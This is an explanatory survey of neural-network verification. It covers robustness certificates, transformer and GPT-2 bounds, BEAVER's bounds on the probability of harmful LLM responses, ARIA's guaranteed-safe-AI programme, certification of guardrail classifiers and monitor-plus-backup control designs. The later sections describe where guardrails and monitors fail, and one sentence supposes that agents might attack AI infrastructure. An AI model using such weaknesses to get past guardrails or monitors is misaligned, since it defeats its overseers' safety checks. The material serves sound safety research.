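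In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind practical 3-SAT solvers. Verifiers already use this technique. For example, NeuralSAT records combinations of neuron states that cannot occur and skips every case that contains them, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin.

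### Does robustness require more parameters?

Certification could also take more compute because robust networks have to be larger than ordinary ones. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) considered a network with p parameters that learns from n examples with d input values each, where the labels are partly random. They proved that if the network fits the labels more closely than the true underlying rule does, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. Keeping the constant near 1 therefore requires on the order of nd parameters, whereas about n are enough to fit the labels if the network doesn't have to be smooth.

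The argument has three steps:

1. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. This property of the data is called isoperimetry, and it holds for normal distributions and for points spread evenly over a sphere.
2. One such function, chosen in advance, therefore fits n random labels with a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²).
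3. A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

About nd parameters are also enough. A function can store every training example and place a small smooth bump around each, which takes n(d + 1) numbers. Such a function would be useless on new images, so the law concerns fitting the training data, not accuracy on a test set.

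Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust network for ImageNet would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. The estimate used 14 million images of about 200,000 values each and assumed that natural images vary in far fewer ways, so that their effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller. It is proportional to the number of images, so a billion photographs would need about 0.7 to 7 trillion parameters, while the 1.3 million training images in the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet would need only about 1 to 10 billion. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, is already in that range.

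Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison "highly speculative". They cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is about 40, which would reduce the figure for its 14 million images to roughly 600 million parameters. They also checked the law against experiments on handwritten digits, for which it predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at only 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million.

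#### Why the law says little about today's certificates

The radius affects the result more than any of these uncertainties. The theorem scales distances so that different examples are about 1 apart, so a Lipschitz constant near 1 means robustness to changes almost as large as the difference between two images. Unrelated photographs of 224 by 224 pixels are on the order of 100 apart in ℓ2 distance, about 700 times the radius of 36/255. The required number of parameters is proportional to the square of the radius, so the law gives about nd/500,000 at 36/255. Even if nd is 10¹¹, that is 200,000 parameters, fewer than any certified ImageNet network has.

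The proven constants are also weak. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the law with every constant written out. For a Lipschitz constant of 1 and nd = 10¹¹, its lower bound on model size is at most about 380,000 parameters, although Peter did not try to optimise the constants.

The law also applies only to certified networks that fit some of the noise in their training labels, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early could avoid its conclusion. Lipschitz networks generally have trouble fitting their training images at all. Training a large robust network and compressing it into a small one improves the trade-off by only a logarithmic factor.

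Reaching the required size does not guarantee robustness either. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues in which one simple type of model is not robust at any size, while another becomes robust at about nd parameters.

Without isoperimetry, far fewer parameters might be enough. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concludes that about n parameters may suffice for some datasets of n examples, and that adding data can make a smooth fit harder. According to Peter, a bound by Wu, Huang and Zhang that holds for any number of parameters grows like n^(1/d), where d is the dimension of the data. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values each, this factor is 1.004, so adding data has a negligible effect unless the effective dimension is very small.

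### More parameters or more data?

Existing networks are better evidence than the law about whether certified models have to be larger. LipNeXt has more than six times as many parameters as BEiT-large, the classifier in Carlini and colleagues' smoothed system, but it labels only 57.0% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, compared with 88.6% for BEiT-large. Part of the difference is because BEiT-large learned from more images. Even so, a Lipschitz network would probably have to be much larger than an ordinary network to match its accuracy, if it could match it at all. Smoothing doesn't require a larger network because it uses an ordinary one.

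Extra data can reduce the need for a larger model. Hu and colleagues trained the same 256-million-parameter LipNeXt with and without images from a diffusion model. The table compares LipNeXt's certified accuracy, in per cent, with BRONet's.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 | CIFAR-100, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 70.6 | 42.5 | 40.2 | 20.3 |
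| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 78.3 | 54.5 | 49.1 | 27.2 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 73.2 | 43.3 | 44.1 | 22.2 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 79.2 | 54.9 | 51.2 | 27.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 81.7 | 55.8 | 55.2 | 28.3 |

Generated images raised LipNeXt's four certified accuracy figures by 5.3 to 11.6 points. Without those images, quadrupling the model from 64 to 256 million parameters changed the same figures by between −2.6 and +2.8 points. With generated images, BRONet comes within about two points of a LipNeXt nearly four times its size, and at the larger radius their accuracies are almost equal.

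Size still helps once data is plentiful. Doubling LipNeXt to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.0 points at a radius of 36/255, but by only 0.8 at 108/255. On these two small data sets, at least, a shortage of images has limited certified accuracy more than a shortage of parameters.

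## Which guarantees have been obtained for transformers and language models?

Verifiers have proved local robustness for image transformers with about 70,000 parameters, but they cannot yet prove it for a complete language model, even one as small as GPT-2 (124 million parameters). For GPT-2, they have proved narrower properties of single layers and attention heads. Other guarantees apply to models with up to 70 billion parameters, but they bound the probability of a bad response to one fixed prompt and do not cover changes to the prompt.

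### What counts as a small change to a text?

Pixels can change slightly, but words cannot, so a certificate for text first needs a definition of the texts it covers. Researchers mainly use three:

- **Synonyms.** The set contains every sentence that someone can make by swapping words for listed synonyms.
- **Edits.** An attacker may insert, delete or replace up to r words.
- **Embedding distance.** The set contains everything within a radius ε of the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the tokens inside the model.

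A 20-word sentence with four synonyms for each word has about 95 trillion versions, too many to check one by one. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) instead encloses the embeddings of each word's synonyms in the smallest convex set. Together, these sets contain every version of the sentence, but they also contain blends of embeddings that match no real word, and a proof may fail because of one of these blends. Many sentences cannot be certified by any method, because a synonym does change the model's prediction. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a dictionary synonym, GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21% of cases.

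Embedding distance suits existing verifiers best, because the set of allowed inputs is the same kind of ball as for images. But the radii are very small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses radii of about 0.001 to 0.002 and estimates that these are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the ball contains no text except the original.

Insertions and deletions cause a different problem because they shift every later word. According to Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, earlier verifiers either required the text to keep its length or worked only on recurrent networks, which read one word at a time. Their solution is to treat a one-layer decoder-only transformer as a two-layer recurrent network. The two can compute the same result because each token in a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for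 language models, uses information only from itself and earlier tokens. This equivalence covers one layer, whereas GPT-2 has twelve.

Some useful properties allow the model's answer to change. *NLP Verification* (2024), an overview of the field, describes one called under-sensitivity, which requires that deleting words from the input does not make the model more confident.

### Why attention is hard to bound

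An attention head computes three lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. The score sⱼ of token j is the dot product of the current token's query with token j's key, usually divided by the square root of the length of the lists. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights aⱼ that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵣ)
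output = Σ aⱼvⱼ

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers and identified two difficulties with attention. The first is that an attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, which are both uncertain. The score is therefore quadratic in the input, and CROWN's linear bounds fit it less well than they fit an ordinary layer, where fixed weights multiply uncertain inputs. The second is that each position's output also depends on the other positions, so uncertainty about one token spreads to many others.

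Each attention head in GPT-2 uses queries and keys that are lists of 64 numbers. If every number in a query and a key is 1 and can change by up to 0.1 in either direction, each product lies between 0.81 and 1.21, and interval bounds put the score between 6.48 and 9.68. The exponential of the score can then vary by a factor of about 25, and the ratio between two tokens' weights by a factor of about 600. Real changes to the input rarely have an effect this large, because the numbers all depend on the same few tokens and cannot change independently.

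Softmax adds another source of error if a verifier bounds each weight separately. In an example from *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Because softmax weights must sum to 1 and the lower limits already do, the weights are exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A verifier that treats them separately would still allow the second weight to equal the first.

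Transformers remain harder to verify than other networks, which *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) attributes to softmax attention. The paper exactly solves one step of verification, finding the lowest value of a weighted average Σ cⱼaⱼ when each score can be anywhere in its own interval. Raising a token's score moves the average towards that token's c. At the minimum, every token with a c below the average therefore has its highest possible score, and every token with a c above it has its lowest. After sorting K tokens by c, a verifier needs to compare only about K combinations instead of 2ᴷ. No valid method that uses only the score intervals can give a better bound, so any further improvement at this step requires tracking how the scores depend on one another.

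Layer normalisation, which transformers apply before or after each attention layer, causes similar losses. It subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their spread:

LN(x) = g(x − mean) / √(variance + 0.00001) + b

Here g and b are learned. The numerator and the divisor depend on the same numbers, but interval bounds ignore this. If both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, interval bounds allow any quotient from 0.82 to 1.22, even if the two always change in proportion and the quotient is constant.

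The squares of a token's normalised values add up to at most d, the length of its list. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses this to cap each value, before multiplying by g, at √(d − 1), which is 27.7 for GPT-2 (d = 768). The cap stops the bounds from growing without limit, but typical normalised values are around 1, so bounds that wide are nearly useless.

### Vision transformers in the 2026 contest

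The contest's two vision transformers avoid some of this difficulty because their designers replaced the usual normalisation. The winner proved 123 of 200 queries for these networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. The networks have two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, far fewer than the CNN-7 trained for a radius of 2/255. GPT-2 has about 1,600 times as many parameters as the larger of the two.

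Branch and bound is also weaker on transformers than on ReLU networks, because a ReLU neuron becomes linear after one split, while the exponentials in softmax stay curved however many times a verifier divides their range. α,β-CROWN splits on such functions with an extension called GenBaB, according to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

The contest's rules provide no way to confirm the 200 proofs that a lower-placed tool reported. A tool gains 10 points for a correct result and loses 150 for an incorrect one, but a claimed proof counts as incorrect only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed if no tool finds an adversarial example.

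### Certificates for parts of GPT-2

Researchers have so far proved statements about components of pretrained language models. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) can bound how much a single attention head directly adds to the gap between the scores of two candidate next tokens, if the scale of the final layer normalisation stays fixed. This doesn't certify the model's answer, because GPT-2 has 144 heads and the others can change too.

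*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tests whether an attention head keeps giving the most attention to the same token. Earlier research had labelled two heads in GPT-2's first layer as duplicate-token heads, which attend to the previous occurrence of a repeated word. The table gives the results for 60 sentences with a repeated name. The first column of figures gives the share of unaltered sentences in which the head behaves as described, and the other columns give certified shares.

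| Head | Unaltered | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

These first-layer results use only proved bounds. Results for deeper layers also depend on a sampled error estimate and the safety factor discussed in the first section, so they are not certificates in the strict sense. A larger trial applied the same method to GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. The method certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks and random sampling found no violation in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes. The network's 8,192 uncertain input values correspond to only eight tokens.

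Ladner and Althoff studied networks that researchers use to interpret language models. Each network imitates part of a model but has features that people can label, such as one for text about pathogens. An auditor who relies on the labels needs to know that the imitation stays accurate when someone rewords the input. Ladner and Althoff proved upper limits on its error for GPT-2, layer by layer. Retraining the imitation of layer 6 to make it easier to verify cut the limit by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features.

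Their proofs start from the values that reach each layer, not from the sentence itself. The researchers ran reworded sentences through GPT-2, recorded these values, and verified the region around them. Another rewording could produce values outside that region. To certify the whole model, they propose proving that all of each block's possible outputs fall inside the region verified for the next block. The regions are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6.

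### Can a transformer have a small Lipschitz constant?

A known Lipschitz constant would remove the need to bound attention separately for each input. But Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, argue that global Lipschitz limits do not suit language models. They object that the limits apply to distances between embeddings rather than changes to text, that the bounds multiply across layers, that attention loses the sharp contrasts it needs, and that training sacrifices accuracy for tiny certified radii. They make this argument in one paragraph that cites earlier papers.

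The problem with multiplying bounds is even worse for ordinary attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Consider a head whose queries, keys and values all equal the tokens themselves, and three tokens that are single numbers: 0, t and −t. For the first token, all the scores are 0, so the weights are equal and the output is 0. If that token moves by a small amount δ, the scores of the other two become δt and −δt, and the output moves by about δ(1 + 2t²)/3. The output therefore moves about 67 times as far as the token when t = 10 and 6,667 times as far when t = 100, and this ratio grows without limit as t increases. The growth comes from the dot product rather than from softmax, which *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2.

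Layer normalisation keeps the tokens from becoming arbitrarily large, which makes the constant finite but not small. When a token's numbers are almost equal, the divisor in the formula above is close to √0.00001, so the layer can stretch distances by a factor of 316 (with g = 1). GPT-2 has 25 such layers. Even if attention and all other parts had a constant of 1, the standard bound for the whole model would be about 10⁶². Real inputs rarely come near this worst case, but a certificate based on that bound would have to allow for it.

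The bounds do not have to multiply in this way. LipNeXt keeps the product at 1, but it has no attention, so it does not resolve the objection for language models. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) addresses language models by limiting the constant during training. Other researchers have designed forms of self-attention with a constant of 1.

The claim about sharp contrasts is weaker than it looks. To reverse its weights on two tokens from 99% and 1% to 1% and 99%, a head must change the difference between their scores by 9.2. If that difference has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the input has to move by at least 9.2. But two unrelated tokens, each a normalised list of 768 numbers, are about 39 apart, so a head with this limit could still respond sharply to a different word. The limit does prevent sharp responses to much smaller changes, which is the purpose of a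 robustness guarantee.

The objection about embedding distance is sound, but it applies to any certificate for a ball of embeddings, including those for GPT-2's heads. The objection about lost accuracy is the best supported, since LipNeXt is far less accurate on ImageNet than the much smaller BEiT-large, even if extra training data explains part of the difference.

The alternative from Agarwal and colleagues is much further from practical use. They convert a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a finite number of states, for which verification methods already exist. The conversion needs a table with one row and one column for every text up to a chosen length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of up to two tokens, the table would have about 2.5 billion rows.

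### Smoothing over words

Randomized smoothing does not require bounds on attention, because it uses only the model's predictions. For text, the noise has to alter words. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and replaces them with synonyms, while *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes words at random.

A simple version of random deletion shows what such a certificate requires. Suppose each word is deleted with probability δ, a classifier gives the same label to a fraction p of the shortened copies, and an attacker replaces r words.

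1. With probability δʳ, all r replaced words disappear. The shortened copy is then the same as if the attacker had done nothing.
2. The attack can therefore lower the label's share by at most 1 − δʳ.
3. The label keeps its majority if p − (1 − δʳ) is above one-half.

The next table applies this rule to a text of 200 words.

| Deletion probability | Words left on average | Replacements covered, p = 0.95 | Replacements covered, p = 1 |
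|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 59 | 68 |

To cover five replaced words, the classifier has to give the same label on 95% of copies that keep only about 20 of the 200 words. This may be possible for recognising the topic of a review, but not for following detailed instructions. More refined calculations, gentler noise or a narrower set of attacks, such as synonyms only, can improve these figures. As with images, the model's size is not the obstacle. However, the guarantee applies to a vote among fixed labels, so free-form responses would first need a rule for sorting them into classes.

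### Bounding the probability of a bad response

A language model normally samples each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce many responses. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a response follows a given rule. A separate program, called the oracle, checks whether each complete response follows the rule.

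BEAVER explores the possible responses as a tree. Each branch is a token, and the probability of a partial response is the product of the probabilities along its path. At every step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved response. If it is complete, the oracle checks it; otherwise, one run of the model gives the probability of every next token. The lower limit is the total probability of the responses that passed. The upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of those that failed.

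Suppose a prompt has one complete response that satisfies the rule, with probability 0.6, and two partial responses, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. The limits on the probability of satisfying the rule are then 0.6 and 1. BEAVER next expands the more probable partial response into two complete ones with probability 0.15 each, only one of which passes. The limits become 0.75 and 0.85. Wadhwa and colleagues classify a prompt as risky if the probability of satisfying the rule is below 0.9, so this prompt is certainly risky, even though BEAVER has not expanded the other partial response.

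The tests covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each task had 300 prompts that combine an ordinary request with an instruction meant to provoke bad behaviour. One oracle was a program that detects insecure code, and another was a classifier for toxic language. Responses were limited to 32 tokens. "Open" prompts are those that BEAVER could not settle.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic language: risky / safe / open |
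|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER certifies prompts as risky more often than as safe. Across all five models, it certified about 14% of prompts as safe on each task. It finds many more risky prompts than a method that draws random responses and adds up their probabilities. On toxic language, it certified 7.6 times as many, with less than a quarter of the model runs. Each prompt took about two minutes, and the 70-billion-parameter model needed only two H100 processors.

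That model is 35 times as large as LipNeXt, but the two guarantees cover different things. A robustness certificate covers many inputs and requires the same answer for all of them. BEAVER covers many possible outputs for one prompt, so its result no longer applies if a user changes a single word. Like smoothing, BEAVER only runs the model and therefore needs no bounds on attention, but unlike smoothing, it has no sampling error for a given prompt.

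Wadhwa and colleagues extended the result to many prompts by sampling. In a test with leaked email addresses, they concluded with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42% of the prompts in their chosen distribution were risky. This conclusion is statistical and applies only to that distribution, so it would not rule out a harmful prompt that an attacker searched for.

They also used BEAVER to test whether the written reasoning of two models predicts their answers. Checking only the reasoning would have missed some risky answer distributions. When the reasoning contained secure draft code, BEAVER still certified the answer distribution as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

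The guarantee depends on the classifier used as the oracle, so a toxic sentence that the classifier misses counts as a pass. The guarantee also applies only to the model's unmodified probabilities. The method needs access to these probabilities, and companies that offer a model only through an online service usually do not provide them in full.

The main obstacle to wider use is response length. If every token in the most likely response has a probability of 0.9, a 32-token response has a probability of about 3%, and BEAVER can find and check it. A 1,000-token response would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, so BEAVER could check only a negligible share of the complete responses, and the lower limit would stay close to zero. BEAVER might still prove that a prompt is risky if the response breaks the rule early, but it could not prove that a prompt is safe.

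## What does the gap mean for certifying general-purpose AI?

No known deterministic method can certify the robustness of a frontier model, but the size gap does not prove that certification is impossible. A bigger obstacle is that a certificate needs a precisely stated property, and nobody has written one that captures "harmless". Many researchers therefore try to prove something about a smaller component, the surrounding system or the model's outputs, rather than certify the model itself.

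### The argument from size

A pessimist could argue as follows:

1. The largest certified networks are far smaller than frontier models.
2. The gap is not closing.
3. Therefore, nobody can certify a general-purpose model.

The first premise is true of deterministic certificates of local robustness, since Kimi K3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters as LipNeXt, but it is not true of every guarantee. Randomized smoothing has no limit on model size, and BEAVER has bounded the probability of bad responses from a 70-billion-parameter model.

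The second premise is partly true. The verification contest's largest network is the same as in 2022. Lipschitz networks have grown faster than frontier models since 2022, but more slowly if measured from 2023.

The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. A trend describes what people have built so far, and no known theorem limits the size of a certifiable network. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and for several methods the compute needed for a certificate grows no faster than the size of the model. A future general-purpose model could also be designed to be certifiable, as the image classifier LipNeXt was.

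Accuracy is a better reason for pessimism. A LipNeXt with 2.8 trillion parameters would match K3 in size, but at LipNeXt's recent rate of improvement it would still leave about half of ImageNet images uncertified at a radius of 36/255, and it could only classify images.

### Robustness is not safety

A local robustness certificate shows that a model's answer stays the same, whether or not the answer is good. A model that gave instructions for making a nerve agent, and kept giving them however the user reworded the request, would be robust. Image classification avoids this problem because every test image has a correct label and certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but a general-purpose assistant has no equivalent set of correct answers.

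To certify a model, someone has to write down what it should do. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, 2025) recounts that even robustness had to be specified, because highly accurate networks turned out to lack it. Robustness can be defined in one line of mathematics, but harmlessness is much harder to define because it depends on facts outside the text, such as who is asking and what they will do with the answer. For example, the same description of a software flaw can help one reader repair a system and another break into it.

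In practice, researchers replace the missing definition with something learned from examples, such as BEAVER's classifier for toxic language.

Researchers can write real specifications for narrow tasks. The contest's ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have ten properties to prove. For the MetaRoom networks, which recognise indoor objects, the property is that the answer stays the same when the camera moves slightly. A camera movement is easier to interpret than a pixel radius, but the movements are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give examples of 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees.

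Language models might help by translating ordinary requirements into formal ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of language models that plan and carry out actions. On a single benchmark, models translated plain descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Such errors are easy to miss because a proof against the wrong specification can still succeed. The review gives most of its main findings the lowest grade of certainty, and newer models may do much better.

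### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers propose proving that an AI system's actions are safe instead of proving that its network is robust. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that the computations of an artificial general intelligence are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions. They believe people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define formal "guardrails" on those actions. An AI would then have to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends.

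This scheme does not depend on the size of the network, because the proof is about the AI's action, not the calculation that produced it. It could therefore work even with an AI that nobody understands. Tegmark and Omohundro say their approach is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. They expect it to become increasingly routine with advances in automated theorem proving and in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside.

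*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis by its current director, Ammann, gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing.

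#### A drone as a small example

The verification contest includes small versions of this framework. In one benchmark, a neural network controls a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions. The proof that the drone is stable uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy. If its value falls at every step, the drone must eventually settle. The verifier has to show that the value falls from every state in a given region, not just near one test input, so the result is much more informative about safety than a local robustness certificate.

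Another benchmark covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Its networks classify states as safe or unsafe, and the verifier must prove that no state classified as safe leads to one classified as unsafe.

These problems are very small. The drone benchmark's network has 275 parameters and six inputs, and the control networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The drone example also approximates the equations of motion with a small ReLU network, so that verifiers have only one kind of non-linear function to handle. A proof therefore holds for the approximate drone, and someone still has to show that the real one behaves the same way.

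#### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson made a much broader version of this objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Formal proofs work on complete sets of rules and symbols, and Dickson argued that chemistry and biology have no such rules. Dickson also argued that even with the rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about the physical world.

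Similar doubts predate these proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who feared that a proof might become irrelevant the next time physics is revised. He also suspected that any AGI with such a proof would need an infeasible amount of computing power.

A defender can reply that a world model does not have to be exact. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the aim of "soundly" over-approximating a domain, meaning the model allows everything that could really happen and some things that could not. A proof that covers everything the model allows therefore also covers reality. Interval bounds work the same way, and in both cases the verifier cannot prove anything if the over-approximation is too loose. A model of the human body or a financial market that was certain to cover reality would probably be too loose to be useful.

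Ammann's thesis also includes monitors that compare new observations with the world model while the system runs. A monitor can detect that the model is wrong only after something unexpected has happened, which may be too late if the harm is irreversible.

Dickson's objection is more serious in some domains than in others. Engineers already have good models of computer networks and electrical grids, but no comparable model predicts how people will use a piece of advice. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim about social systems is therefore the weakest part of their argument.

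### ARIA's programme in 2026

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million, no longer aims to put a verified "gatekeeper" in front of powerful AI. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could work under mathematical safety guarantees in areas such as energy and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through verifiable gatekeeper frameworks.

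The first large change came in November 2025. Shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled its £18 million competition for a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the director, explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

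ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. An earlier version of the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, states that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

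ARIA is inviting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, according to the latest version of its *Safeguarded AI* page. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system. The programme ends in late 2027.

Neither reason for the change was that a proof had failed. ARIA did not conclude that verified gatekeepers are impossible, but it never tested the original idea at full scale. If the new programme succeeds, it will make software harder to break, even for attackers who use AI, but it will not show that a frontier model is safe.

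### Certifying a smaller part

A developer can certify a guardrail, a small component that screens a language model's inputs or outputs, instead of the whole model. Many guardrails use a transformer to turn text into a list of numbers and a much smaller classifier to label the list. Verifiers can handle the classifier, but the developer still has to trust the transformer.

#### Four thousand parameters

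The contest's safeNLP benchmark has two small networks that classify Sentence-BERT's output, each with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, because EU law requires an honest answer. The other deals with medical questions.

The rewordings that define each box include changed letters, changed words and entirely new phrasing. The contest used 1,080 boxes and allowed 20 seconds for each proof. The benchmark's designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems.

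#### The last layer of a guardrail

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied a similar idea to larger guardrails. They trained three classifiers for harmful text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and studied only the last step. This step, the classification head, computes a weighted sum of the transformer's final list of numbers x and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

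score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The guardrail flags the text if the score is above a threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers, so the head has 4,097 parameters, or about one for every two million in the model.

Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each transformer and enclosed the resulting lists in a box. The lowest score in a box is easy to find because σ always rises with z and interval bounds are exact for a single layer.

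Kezins and colleagues tested three classifiers with two thresholds, and every box failed. Splitting the texts into clusters with a separate box for each did not help. They conclude that the classifiers have provable safety holes.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. Some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold. A box that contains one of these texts must fail, and running the classifier on the texts reveals the same errors without a proof. Boxes in so many dimensions also include large regions with no real texts, so a box could fail even if the classifier caught every real toxic text. If each of 4,096 numbers moved the sum up or down by 1 at random, the total would typically move by about 64, but at a corner of the box they can all push it the same way and move it by 4,096.

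The boxes also miss many new texts. The single box for Llama-3.1-8B contained only 23% of the toxic texts that Kezins and colleagues held out, so even a successful proof would not have applied to the other 77%.

Their second method replaces the box with one or more Gaussian distributions fitted to the toxic texts and calculates how much of their probability mass scores above the threshold. The table compares the result with the classifiers' performance on 100 toxic and 100 harmless test texts. The lower thresholds for BERT and GPT-2 are the highest that still catch every toxic test text.

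| Classifier | Threshold | Toxic texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 80% |

Kezins and colleagues call these estimates probabilistic certificates, but they are weaker than those from randomized smoothing. Smoothing limits the chance of error for any input, while the Gaussian estimate assumes that toxic texts follow the fitted distribution. The Llama result suggests that they do not, because catching 100 texts out of 100 would be almost impossible if the true rate were 80%. For this model, Kezins and colleagues had to ignore correlations between the numbers, which may explain the poor fit. Even if the fit were good, an attacker would look for texts unlike those in the sample.

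The highest estimates also come at a price. With the lower threshold, the GPT-2 guardrail would block 83 of the 100 harmless texts.

#### What trusting the transformer leaves unproved

Let E be the transformer that turns a text into numbers, h the small classifier and T the set of texts that the guardrail should catch. The desired guarantee is

h(E(t)) = "harmful" for every text t in T.

The verifier proves that h(v) = "harmful" for every list v in a region R. To conclude that h(E(t)) = "harmful" for every t in T, someone must also prove that E(t) lies in R for every such t. That is a claim about the whole transformer, so the size gap applies again.

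The certificate is useful only for texts that nobody has run through the guardrail, because the guardrail's output for any other text is already known. For untried texts the missing step remains unproved, and running the transformer on known texts does not solve that problem. Certifying the head is a worthwhile check on one component, but it provides little evidence about whether an attacker can get past the guardrail.

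#### Proofs about the surrounding system

Ordinary software that limits what a model can do is a better candidate for certification. If a program rejects every payment above £100, a proof that it does so holds whatever the model requests and however large the model is. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends formal verification for the infrastructure used to train and run AI, partly because agents might attack it. It also acknowledges that verification cannot eliminate all risks.

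Ammann describes a version for physical systems. A main controller, which could be a large neural network, is paired with a monitor and a simple backup controller. The monitor switches control to the backup when the system comes too close to danger. The proof has to show that the backup can keep the system safe starting from any state in which the monitor might switch to it, so the proof does not need to cover the main controller's calculations.

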